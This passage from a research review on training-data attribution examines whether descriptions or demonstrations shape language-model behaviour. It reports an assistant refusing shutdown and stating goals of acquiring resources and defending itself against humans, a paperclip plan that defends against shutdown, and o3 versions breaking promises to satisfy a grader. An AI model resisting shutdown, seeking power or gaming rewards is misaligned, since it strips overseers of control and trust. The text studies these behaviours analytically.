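| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Gender comes after the name | – | – | – | – | 0.87 | – |

Suppose the demonstrations lead a model to expect 20 percent of a country's teachers to be women, while the descriptions say almost all are. The shift of 0.52 nats in the largest GPT-3 model would raise that expectation to 30 percent. The shift of 1.46 nats in Llama-2 7B, the most responsive model, would raise it to 52 percent. Meinke and Evans estimate that a model relying entirely on the descriptions would reach about 90 percent, which would take a shift of 3.6 nats. The demonstrations therefore still had considerable influence on even Llama-2 7B.

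Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, because Berglund and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with size. But among GPT-3 models, a more than 400-fold increase in size less than doubled the effect, and Llama-2 13B responded less than Llama-2 7B. Model family made more difference. Llama-2 7B shifted about four times as far as the GPT-3 model of nearly the same size, although differences in fine-tuning may explain this.

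Realized descriptions increased the effect in all six models, and most in the smallest ones. In an online discussion of *Tell, don't show*, one of its authors said the increase was smaller than a Bayesian view would predict. A Bayesian learner would give new descriptions considerably more weight after seeing others come true.

### Controls against word matching

A simpler explanation is that the model learned which words occur together. A sentence saying that most teachers in Italy are female puts "Italy" close to "female", which could be enough to make "Female" more likely after a prompt naming Italy. Meinke and Evans guarded against this from the start by stating half of the descriptions negatively. A sentence saying that Italy has hardly any male teachers puts "male" close to "Italy", so "male" and "female" occur about equally often across the whole set.

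In the first control in the table, the researchers prompted models trained on the original descriptions with the capital city instead of the country. In the second, the descriptions named only large cities, and the prompt named the country. The inference is weaker here, since a country's teachers need not resemble those of its cities. In the third, "man" and "woman" replaced "male" and "female", so the words the model had to produce never appeared beside the country's name.

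The last control put the teacher's name before the gender in the demonstrations, so the model had to choose a man's or a woman's name before it reached the word "Male" or "Female". The researchers trained one model per dataset and sampled 1,000 profiles for each of 12 countries. Some samples repeated a description instead of giving a profile, but more than 90 percent of samples contained a gender the researchers could count.

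The effect shrank in almost every control but stayed positive, and nearly all the results were statistically significant. The models more likely made some use of what the sentences meant than relied only on associations from pretraining, such as Milan with Italy or "woman" with "female". Association alone should push in both directions about equally when half of the sentences are negative.

This conclusion is weakest for the smallest model. Without the words "male" and "female", its effect fell from 0.31 to 0.02 nats, so word matching may explain most of the original effect. The largest GPT-3 model kept two-thirds of its effect in the same control. Larger models also have a clearer advantage in two of the controls than in the original task, which suggests that small models reached similar scores partly by cruder means.

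These controls could help test attribution methods. When a description names only Milan, word overlap with a prompt about Italian teachers can't distinguish it from descriptions about other countries. If an influence function still ranked the Milan sentences highest, it would have detected a connection that BM25 could not.

For a third task, again about weather, Meinke and Evans trained the largest GPT-3 model on reports in which rain became steadily more or less common from January to October, along with descriptions calling November sunny and December rainy, or the reverse. The descriptions had an effect of 0.34 nats (±0.17), enough to raise the predicted chance of rain from 20 to 26 percent.

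In one variation, sunny and rainy years alternated. The model learned this pattern and continued it in years it had not seen, but the descriptions had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22). This variation had only four runs, but the interval excludes an effect as large as the one for months. *Tell, don't show* does not explain this result.

### A target for influence scores

Meinke and Evans measured effects by retraining and did not compute influence scores. Their result is still a useful reference for attribution because it gives the causal effect of a whole group of descriptions when the training set also contains demonstrations.

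An investigator could compare the two approaches directly. The query f would be s times the log-odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" for a held-out item, and the investigator would compute a score for every description in a D+US model trained on N documents. If the approximation held,

DAE ≈ (1/N) · Σ score(d), summed over the unrealized descriptions d.

Close agreement between the scores and the DAE would be surprising, because the scores are local estimates and the DAE compares two separately trained models whose training sets differ by hundreds of documents.

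A less demanding test would check only the signs of the scores. The descriptions might prescribe giving advice about ankles in one run and refusing to give it in another. The two versions share almost all their words, so a word search would rank them about equally for a question about a sprained ankle. If the query were the log-odds of "Sure", without the factor s, the first version should get positive scores and the second negative ones. Chats in which the assistant refuses questions about knees and elbows should also get negative scores. A method that only detected the topic would fail this test.

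Any such comparison would need many training runs. The confidence interval for D+US implies a standard deviation of about 0.77 nats between runs, which is larger than the average effect. Runs vary partly because each uses different body parts and objects, and partly because of chance in training. The paper's sign test gives a p-value of 0.1 percent, which is consistent with 17 of the 20 runs moving in the prescribed direction.

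The experiments also lack a condition with descriptions and no demonstrations, so it is unclear how the demonstrations influenced the small effect of the descriptions. They may have reduced this effect by teaching the model to refuse all medical questions, or increased it by teaching the model the "Sure" and "Sorry" openings through which the descriptions could show their effect. Training on each kind of document alone, on both and on neither would distinguish these possibilities.

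### Later tests on newer models

These 2023 findings are about models that are now old. Meinke and Evans repeated the teacher task on one newer model, davinci-002, and found 0.46 nats (±0.39) over four runs, compared with 0.69 for the original model, also over four runs. Nobody appears to have published an exact replication on a current model, but several later experiments test parts of the result.

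The trading-ship study by Baines and colleagues comes closest to setting descriptions against demonstrations in one training set, though it used them in successive stages instead of mixing them. In one experiment, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on the charter documents and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and taking the cheapest crew led to the same choice. In tests where the two rules led to different choices, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time, against 37 percent for a control model that had not been trained on the documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13 percent, against 5 percent for the control.

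The documents kept more of their effect than the fall from 90 to 13 percent suggests, because the conflicting demonstrations also changed the control model. By the DAE formula, the documents' effect on the choice between the two crews fell from about 3 nats to 1.1, which was still larger than the effect in the medical task. The model could also still state the charter's rules about as well as before.

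About half of those documents contained worked examples. Baines and colleagues tested documents with and without them on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Compliance rose from 22 to 65 percent with the examples, but only to 37 percent without them. The smaller rise is about 0.7 nats, close to the 2023 figure for medical advice. After the conflicting 2 percent, neither version did noticeably better than the control. Most conditions had a single training run. One of the supposedly general documents printed in the paper also includes a short hypothetical case, so even this comparison does not isolate pure description.

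Realized descriptions had a much larger effect in a study that gave them a separate stage of training. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) used the source code of short Python functions as descriptions and worked calculations on particular inputs as demonstrations. They first trained Qwen3-14B on 100 functions with both code and calculations, then on another 100 with code alone. The model could then compute the second group's outputs correctly 37 percent of the time, whereas either stage alone gave it little or no ability to do so. After the first stage, training on one function's code taught the model about as much as training on up to 100 worked calculations.

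The weak effect of realized descriptions in 2023 may therefore have been due partly to mixing all the training documents together. But the tasks also differ in that the code did not conflict with any demonstrations. In a further test on ciphers, Cook and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples that overrepresented certain letter shifts. Training on both these examples and the cipher's code made the model more accurate across shifts than training on either alone.

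Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adapted the idea behind the DAE to two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in its reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on synthetic documents stating that the automated grader rewards finishing a task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the grader's and leadership's preferences. They then tested whether the model would break an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task. The early version broke it 40 percent of the time after the first set of documents and 24 percent after the second. For the late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent.

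Comparing two copies cancels any effect that both sets of documents share. In the early version, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The gap between the copies grew from about 0.7 nats in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. Half of each figure is the fairer comparison with the DAE, since the two copies move in opposite directions. The reinforcement learning between the two versions made the model more than five times as sensitive to these documents, even though it included none of them. An accurate attribution method would give the same documents much higher scores in the later model.

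## Tracing an AI assistant's role-play to stories and articles

The experiments with fictional chatbots, teachers and trading ships tested the effects of chosen documents. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues instead started with odd replies from an AI assistant and searched the pretraining text for passages that had made those replies more likely. They reported that the largest models previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

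The assistant was an early research system that the AI company Anthropic had fine-tuned for conversation. The researchers computed influence on four pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. These had 810 million to 52 billion parameters, all smaller than the assistant's model. The scores therefore concern how such replies became possible before fine-tuning and can't explain why the finished assistant gave one reply rather than another. For each reply, the researchers scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about five billion tokens in total, which is only a fraction of the pretraining data.

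### Three replies and the passages behind them

In the first exchange, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and adds that it enjoys living and learning. Grosse and colleagues report that the top passages for the 52-billion-parameter model were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a humanlike way. If so, the main sources were narrated examples. The ten passages they printed are more mixed:

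| Passage, in the order printed | Kind of text |
|---|---|
| A spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind | Story about an AI |
| A man dying of thirst in the desert faces a snake | Story about a human |
| Geometric shapes discuss a one-dimensional world | Unrelated story |
| A blogger attacks a US intelligence report on jihadism | Unrelated commentary |
| Stock replies for a chatbot, many about its feelings | Chat script |
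| An alien considers whether to let humans "continue existing" | Story without an AI |
| A household AI locks its owner in and freezes his bank cards | Story about an AI |
| A car dealer finds that a buyer's payment is worthless | Unrelated story |
| Forum users question a visiting machine intelligence | Role-play about an AI |
| A writer argues that nobody can be forced to donate bone marrow | Argument about consent |

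Only three of the ten passages show a machine as a character in a story or role-play, although the researchers may have based their summary on a longer list. The unrelated passages remained even after the researchers tried to remove spurious results by dropping passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. They also describe the top passage a little generously, writing that Hal, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, pleads with the crew to stay. In the passage, Hal is sorry that they can't stay and asks why, and a crew member suspects that Hal is lonely.

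The chat script is the closest of the ten to a demonstration, because it pairs a user's remarks with a machine's answers. But the machine denies having feelings ("I have no fear"), whereas the assistant claimed to enjoy living. If the script made the assistant's reply more likely, it was probably by making the model more likely to discuss a machine's feelings at all. A document can therefore have the format of a demonstration and a positive score without demonstrating the behavior.

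In the second exchange, the user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. This resembles a well-known AI safety thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The documents Grosse and colleagues found for this exchange were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI, many of them about this scenario.

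Two of the five printed passages clearly fit that account. One warns that an AI might hide its abilities until it can protect itself, and the other explains why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power. Two more are an excerpt from the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation and an interview about abolishing suffering. The top passage is an essay on a computer game in which the player is the paperclip-making AI. It retells the game up to the moment when the last gram of matter becomes a paperclip, so it is an article containing a narrated example.

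In the third and shortest exchange, the assistant is asked about its goals and replies that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against humans. The top passage comes from an article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Of all these passages, this one is the closest to pure description, because it explains how a kind of system would behave and why, and its only example is a hypothetical robot.

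The articles on AI risk are therefore mostly descriptions and the science fiction is mostly narrated examples, but genre is a rough guide. Grosse and colleagues also hired outside readers to summarize the top passages for seven other queries. One of these was also role-play, in which the assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules. Of the six passages summarized for it, three were about AI and another was a story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell.

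### Smaller models and shared words

The same queries gave very different results on the 810-million-parameter model, where a keyword search could have found the top passages. For the refusal to be shut down, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the paperclip plan, the top passage repeated the word "paper" hundreds of times. For the reply about goals, it was a text about hacking *Minecraft* servers that mentioned gathering resources and defending yourself against hostile players.

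The larger model's results depended much less on wording. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten English passages ranked highest for the original. In the smallest model, these passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. This gives some hope of tracing descriptions that share few words with the behavior.

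The result also depends on which of the network's layers are included in the calculation. For the reply about goals, the researchers repeated the search using only the upper, middle or lower third of the 52-billion-parameter model. The upper third returned a passage about businesses that learn to "survive and thrive", a phrase that also occurs in the reply, and the lower third returned one about fake video that contains the word "superintelligent". Only the middle third returned the article about the coffee robot. Many earlier studies used only the final layer to save computation. On a language model, this shortcut would probably miss descriptions more often than demonstrations, because demonstrations tend to share more words with the query.

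All of these scores cover only the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They leave out the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. If a model uses attention to connect a situation with something it has read about that situation, the scores would omit part of a description's influence.

### Imitation, planning and the missing division

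Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-play comes mainly from "examples or descriptions of similar behaviors" in the training data, which suggests imitation rather than sophisticated planning. If the assistant had worked out that a shutdown would frustrate its goals, they would expect the most influential passages to include some about complex plans, but they saw none. They call this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan might draw on so many documents that no single one ranks high. They prefer imitation because it is the simpler explanation.

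This argument treats examples and descriptions as one alternative to planning, so it doesn't address which of the two mattered more. It also uses the word "imitation" too broadly. A model can imitate Hal, who speaks in the first person to people who are leaving. But the coffee robot never speaks, so a model that learned from that article needed out-of-context reasoning to turn a general claim about machines into a first-person statement of its own goals. The article also explains why a goal-directed machine would resist being switched off. A model could have learned from it that AIs in texts tend to resist, or learned the reasoning itself, and the influence score would not distinguish between the two.

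Measuring how much of the influence comes from stories and how much from articles would require labeling many passages and adding up their scores, because the top ten passages account for so little of it. A published score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would make the whole reply about 2.7 times as likely. The coffee article's score of 0.088 means that one more copy would make the reply about 9 percent more likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model, and none of the eight queries plotted had a passage scoring above 1.

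Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, says that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence. But in the paper it summarizes, the top 1 percent of passages supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence for the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. The highest scores for the shutdown reply also follow a distribution with infinite variance, so a total for stories or for articles would depend heavily on whether the sample included a few extreme passages.

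### When the answer comes before the cue

While reading the top passages for factual queries, Grosse and colleagues noticed that word order mattered. For a prompt about the first President of the United States, the influential passages mentioned the office before George Washington's name. To test this, they invented facts that no model could already know, such as that Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia and that gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. They wrote short texts about these facts and calculated how much each would influence the matching query if it were a training document.

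Rewording a text hardly changed its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the office. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office as well made essentially no further difference. The remaining influence came from the name alone, which the text made more likely in general without linking it to the presidency. The results for gleem were similar.

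Translation showed the same pattern. When the query was an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top passages also had English first. One of them scored 0.116 in that order and 0.030 with the languages swapped. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives part of the explanation, which is that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A. It does not require the model to predict A from B. Grosse and colleagues suggest why the model does not store a single fact that works in both directions. A model processes words it has already read from the lowest layers upward, but it forms its detailed predictions of the next word in the top layers. When it trains on "George Washington was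 the first President", it handles the name in the lower layers and predicts the office in the upper ones. To answer who the first President was, it needs to handle the office in the lower layers and predict the name in the upper ones. Different layers have separate weights, so changing one set does not directly update the other.

A test of behavior always supplies the situation first and then looks for the behavior. The sentence "Pangolin answers in German" has the same order. But one paraphrase in the Pangolin training data was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which teaches the model to predict the chatbot's name after the language. If the word-order result carries over to descriptions, this paraphrase should have almost no influence on Pangolin's German replies, apart from any general effect of the word "German".

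Demonstrations don't have this problem, because the user's message always comes before the reply. Stories usually keep the same order. For example, the crew tells Hal that they are leaving, and then Hal responds. Descriptions can put the message and the reply in either order, so as a group they might score lower than demonstrations only because of their phrasing.

This is an extrapolation, because the reversed texts about Astrobia contained the exact words of the answer, whereas a description of Pangolin contains no German sentence. Grosse and colleagues did not reverse any of the articles about AI, but doing so would be easy. For example, one could rewrite the coffee article so that the robot's resistance always comes before the attempt to switch it off, then compare the two versions' scores.

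### The reversal curse

Several of the researchers behind Pangolin trained models on reversed instructions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-1 models of 7 to 30 billion parameters on instructions for answering 1,100 questions. In one version, each instruction gave the question before the answer, and in the other it gave the answer before the question that should prompt it. The training data also included demonstrations of 1,000 of the questions with their answers.

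On the other 100 questions, models trained on question-first instructions answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time, while models trained on answer-first instructions did so less than 7 percent of the time, probably by chance. An accurate attribution method should therefore give high scores only to the question-first instructions. The test is easier than Pangolin's because each instruction contains the exact words the model has to produce.

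Grosse and colleagues caution that real training might generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that their local scores miss. At least in fine-tuning, it mostly doesn't. In another experiment in *The Reversal Curse*, the largest GPT-3 model was fine-tuned on facts about invented celebrities and then asked to name the person who fit a description. It succeeded 97 percent of the time if the training sentences had put the description before the name, and never if they had put the name first. In that case, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. A near-zero score for a description in the wrong order may therefore accurately reflect that the model learned almost nothing useful from it.

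Pretraining is harder to test because a large corpus states common facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens because many facts are rare. Resistance to shutdown is a common topic in writing about AI, so the order in which any one article states the facts may matter little to the model's behavior, though it could still affect which articles the behavior is traced to.

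More recent work suggests that a change in training can partly overcome the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with standard training scored near zero on reversed questions, even though it had seen many other facts in both orders. They then put a copy of each fact, with some words hidden, before the full version, so that the model had to recover the missing words. Accuracy rose to 17 and 45 percent on two sets of invented facts, but fell back to zero if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asked for. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could not tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the step between that fact and an unrelated one, which fits the idea that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

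In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that gave each relation in only one direction. A model with one billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions, up from almost none. They also proved that this can work in a simplified one-layer transformer. Facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthen only the connections from wives to husbands. The added sentences strengthen the connections from each person to themselves, and because training favors the simplest weights that fit the data, the connections from husbands to wives grow as well.

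This makes it harder to sort documents by kind. "The name of Alice is Alice" neither describes her marriage nor demonstrates answering questions about it, but the model can't name Bob's wife without such sentences. They are partly responsible for the answer, yet a reader looking for relevant documents would overlook them.

### Would removing the Hal story have changed anything?

People have cited the Hal passage as a reason to keep stories about dangerous AI out of training data. If such a story made a model object to being shut down, removing it might prevent the objection. In an online discussion of one such proposal, a commenter pointed out that the proposal omitted the second-ranked passage, about the man in the desert. That story has no AI in it, which suggests that the model could have learned about self-preservation from ordinary writing about people. The commenter thought filtering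 might help with a different problem, where a model misbehaves once and then keeps acting as a misaligned AI.

Judging by the paper's numbers, deleting the Hal passage alone would probably change very little. Removing a passage with a score of 0.1, which is unusually high, lowers the probability of the whole reply by about 10 percent. Grosse and colleagues stress that each passage contributes only a small amount. The proposal makes more sense if it means removing all such stories, and the desert passage doesn't refute that version, because a model may learn about the wish to survive from human stories and still need stories about AI to associate that wish with an AI assistant.

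Only retraining could settle this, and the researchers didn't retrain any models. They checked their scores against the local change that influence functions approximate, using an 810-million-parameter model and five queries, including the shutdown and paperclip replies. The closest evidence comes from pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues, in which filtering out most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by about a third. This fits both sides of the dispute, since text about AI had an effect but much of the behavior remained after filtering. The filter also removed stories and articles together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

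## Tracing mathematical reasoning to explanations and worked solutions

The search for the sources of role-play found individual passages but did not produce a count of how many were stories and how many were articles. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made such a count for school mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Mathematics suits this because a statement of a method is easy to tell from a worked example. A textbook can state that the slope of a line is the change in y divided by the change in x, which is a description. It can also show that the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 6/2, or 3, which is close to a demonstration because the test questions ask for this kind of calculation.

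The researchers asked whether models solve such problems by retrieving answers they have already seen. They concluded that the models instead apply procedures learned from general descriptions of a method or from applications of it. Like the earlier explanation of role-play, this conclusion includes both kinds of document without separating their contributions.

### Five million passages and 200 answers

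Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They drew six passages from every training batch, for a total of 5 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They then used EK-FAC to score each passage's influence on 100 answers from each model.

Forty of these answered factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and the researchers chose the questions so that each model got half of them right. Another 40 answered reasoning questions of types the model could solve at least 80 percent of the time. Both models calculated slopes. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The last 20 answered control questions that looked similar but included the answer, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks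 for it.

The query was the model's whole answer, including its intermediate steps. Instruction-tuned versions of the models generated the answers, but the passages' gradients came from the versions before fine-tuning. The scores therefore cover only pretraining, as in the role-play study.

An influence score estimates a change in log-probability, so the researchers checked whether high-scoring examples also affect a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned an earlier 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed some examples and repeated the fine-tuning five times. Accuracy was 57 percent when they removed 2,000 examples at random, 43 percent when they removed the 2,000 with the highest plain gradient dot products, and 38 percent when they used EK-FAC scores instead. On a multiple-choice dataset, they removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples, and accuracy was 81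 percent with random removal, 79 percent with gradient dot products and 74 percent with EK-FAC.

These experiments support using the scores to find groups of examples that matter. But they involve fine-tuning data, and the examples within each dataset share a format, so the experiments can't show whether the scores are accurate for comparing an explanation with a worked solution.

### Missing answers and shared methods

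To test for retrieval, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 highest-ranked passages for each question's answer. They used keywords, a larger Cohere model called Command R+, and their own reading of the matches. For a reasoning question, they also counted the answer as found if its steps appeared in separate passages. In an online account of the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues explain that the percentages cover only questions the model answered correctly:

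| Answer found in the top 500 | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7% | 0% |

The factual percentages amount to 11 and 6 questions out of 20. They don't show that the larger model retrieves less, because its questions were more obscure. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same figures as a sign that the method is weak, since the supporting passages reached the top 500 "in only 30–55% of cases". But a missing answer could mean either that the method failed or that the sample didn't include the right passage.

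For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to a reasoning step in passages outside the top 500, so the sample did contain such answers. For the 7B model, 9 of the 43 passages they found with answers to reasoning steps ranked in the top 0.02 percent, compared with 35 of 73 for factual answers. For the 35B model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, so that comparison is based on very few passages.

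This is reasonable evidence against simple retrieval, but it doesn't favor descriptions over demonstrations, because a worked solution with different numbers demonstrates the same method without containing the answer.

If a passage teaches a method, it should help with every question that needs the method, whatever the numbers. The researchers therefore correlated the scores of all 5 million passages between pairs of questions. Factual questions had almost no correlation with each other, averaging 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. For each reasoning task, the researchers counted how many of its 190 pairs had a higher correlation than any pairing of the task with a question that required no reasoning:

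| Task | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 |
| Slopes | 35B | 138 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 |

The slope questions give the strongest evidence of a shared method. For linear equations, Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

Formatting accounts for part of it in the other tasks too. Two slope answers with identical steps and layout had a correlation of 0.89. Two others that used the same method and reached the same result had a correlation of 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks. The second pair came from the smaller model, so the comparison is loose. As with chat transcripts, sensitivity to formatting would tend to favor worked solutions, because their layout resembles that of the model's answers.

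### How widely the influence was spread

Individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Their total influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models draw on a broader set of passages when they reason.

Reasoning questions showed less total influence than factual ones, but by another measure, a slightly larger share of it was concentrated in the top-ranked passages. Scores near the top of each ranking fell with rank according to a power law. For questions the 35B model answered correctly, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. At those rates, the 100th passage scores 19 percent as much as the first for a reasoning question and 23 percent as much for a factual one.

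The researchers suspect that noise may explain this difference. The question with the steepest decline asked for a slope, and its top passage was a timetable of a lunar eclipse in 1946.

As with role-play, the highest-ranked passages account for only a small part of the influence. In one of the researchers' examples, the top 5 percent of positively scored passages account for about 20 percent of the positive influence. The 500 passages they sorted are far fewer than that top 5 percent, so the balance between explanations and worked solutions may be different across all the passages.

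### Which kinds of document ranked highest

The content analysis covered 10,000 question-passage pairs for each task and model, from 20 questions with 500 passages each. Ruis and colleagues first divided each score by the length of the passage's gradient to reduce noise. They then gave each pair to Command R+ and asked it to choose one or more labels from a list and justify them with quotations. They discarded the label for passages with explicit reasoning steps because Command R+ had applied it to almost everything.

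The labels for the slope questions come closest to separating descriptions from applications. The table lists some of them for the 7B model, and the last column sorts them as far as their wording allows.

| Label | Times assigned | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| Similar arithmetic on similar numbers | 7,312 | Application, but not necessarily to slopes |
| Explains in words how to find the slope of an equation | 3,911 | Description |
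| Explains in words how to find the slope between two points | 2,959 | Description |
| Math that calculates the slope of an equation | 2,921 | Either |
| Math that calculates the slope between two points | 2,490 | Either |
| Mentions slope without explaining it | 1,677 | Neither |
| Code that calculates the slope between two points | 1,633 | Either |
| Code that calculates the slope of an equation | 1,110 | Either |

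If Command R+ labeled the pairs correctly, explanations in words were common near the top. They appeared in at least 39 percent of pairs, and in as many as 69 percent if no pair received both labels. The counts for the 35B model were similar, at 3,869 and 2,747.

It is harder to tell how common worked solutions were, because the labels separate words, mathematics and code rather than general methods and particular cases. One highly ranked passage is a JavaScript function that finds the line through any two points. It contains no worked example, so it counts as a description under the definitions used for the Python experiments of Cook and colleagues. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the formula for the slope. It has the format of an exercise but no numbers to work with.

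Some passages contain both explanations and worked solutions. One collection, which ranked in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, works through exercises on the order of operations and adds a note stating the rule for consecutive multiplication and division. An influence score for the whole passage can't separate the effect of the exercises from that of the rule.

A manual count also casts doubt on the automatic labels. For the 7B model, the researchers found mathematics or code for calculating the slope between two points 38 times among the 2,000 pairs in the top 100 passages for the slope questions, or about 2 percent. Command R+ assigned the corresponding mathematics label to 25 percent of pairs in the top 500 and the code label to 16 percent. Either the manual search missed most of these passages or Command R+ applied the labels far too broadly, as it had with the discarded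 one.

The other tasks are less informative. The arithmetic labels had no category for explaining a method. For linear equations, Command R+ most often assigned the label for mathematics that contains equations without solving them, which it used 13,434 times. (The total can exceed 10,000 because the researchers merged two labels.) It assigned the label for mathematics that solves such an equation only 2,415 times. An unsolved equation neither explains nor demonstrates the method, and it may score highly because it shares notation with the question.

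### What a random sample would add

Even with perfect labels, counting the worked solutions and explanations among the top-ranked passages can mislead, because one type may be more common in the full set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 5 million passages include 100,000 worked solutions and 10,000 explanations, and that the top 500 contains 300 worked solutions and 100 explanations. Worked solutions are three times as common in the top 500, but an individual explanation was more than three times as likely to rank there (1 percent compared with 0.3 percent).

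A developer deciding what to add to a training set needs to know the average influence per document, while someone asking where this model's ability came from needs to know the combined influence of each kind of document. The combined influence could still be greater for worked solutions because there are so many of them.

Ruis and colleagues give no counts of these labels for randomly chosen passages. This omission is more serious because explanations in words appeared about equally often in the two top 500 lists, even though the models' influence scores for the same questions had an average correlation of only 0.02. Both rankings may select mathematical text in general, and the labels may reflect the usual mix of explanations and exercises in such text. Using Command R+ to label a few hundred random passages about slopes would test this without computing any gradients.

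The researchers did correct for base rates when they looked at the passages' sources. For reasoning questions, material from the question-and-answer network StackExchange was 50 times as common in the 7B model's top 50 passages as in the training data, and 62 times as common for the 35B model. Other code was about twice as common as expected over much of the ranking.

But the same sources were also overrepresented among the passages with the most negative scores, meaning those that made the answers less likely. StackExchange and code were overrepresented for the control questions too, which needed no reasoning. A source can appear often at the top because its passages have large effects in both directions on this style of answer. Checking whether this is true of explanations and worked solutions would require labeling the passages at the bottom of the ranking too.

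The ranking also can't show whether explanations or worked solutions would be enough alone. It comes from a single model trained on both, and an explanation may have scored highly only because the model had already learned from worked solutions how to use it. The researchers did not retrain the model on altered pretraining data, which they describe as extremely expensive for a 7B model.

### Training experiments since 2024

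The following year, Cook and colleagues, including Laura Ruis, tested whether describing a multi-step behavior in training is enough to produce it. They consider the 2024 result suggestive evidence, because no earlier work had isolated this question. The two-stage training that their Python functions needed was also necessary for invented grammars. Output from models trained only on a grammar's rules, or only on other grammars with example sentences, scored about as well as random strings of words. Models trained in both stages did far better. This supports the idea that general descriptions can teach a procedure, but it also suggests that their influence depends on demonstrations elsewhere in the data.

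The same experiments support the finding about code. Models learned the functions better from source code than from equivalent English explanations, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

Other studies tested the value of solved problems. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of a 1-billion-parameter model's training data with 500,000 synthetic math problems that took at most 10 steps to solve. The model could then solve some problems that took more than 10 steps, which fits the claim that models learn a method instead of storing answers. *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 and found that problem-solving data improved its math ability more than the same amount of general mathematical text, and that larger shares of problem-solving data worked better.

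Adding more reasoning data does not always lower the loss, though. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), a 150-million-parameter model had the lowest loss when reasoning data made up 20 percent of the mixture and general mathematical web text made up the rest. The loss was almost the same at 10 percent (1.613, compared with 1.608 at 20 percent). In both studies, the general text probably contained worked examples as well as explanations, so neither is a clean comparison of the two.

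*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data, which the 2024 study had left out. Difficult math problems and difficult code examples influenced mathematical reasoning more than easy ones did. This agrees with the earlier result that code matters for mathematics.

Sindlinger and colleagues apply their warning about high scores to the 2024 study too, because it did not verify that its top passages have the property that produced the output.

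Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on data that describes and applies procedures across varied problems, instead of trying to cover every case. This advice is also open to question. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A model already trained on thousands of explanations of slope may gain little from another, even if the earlier ones rank among the most influential.

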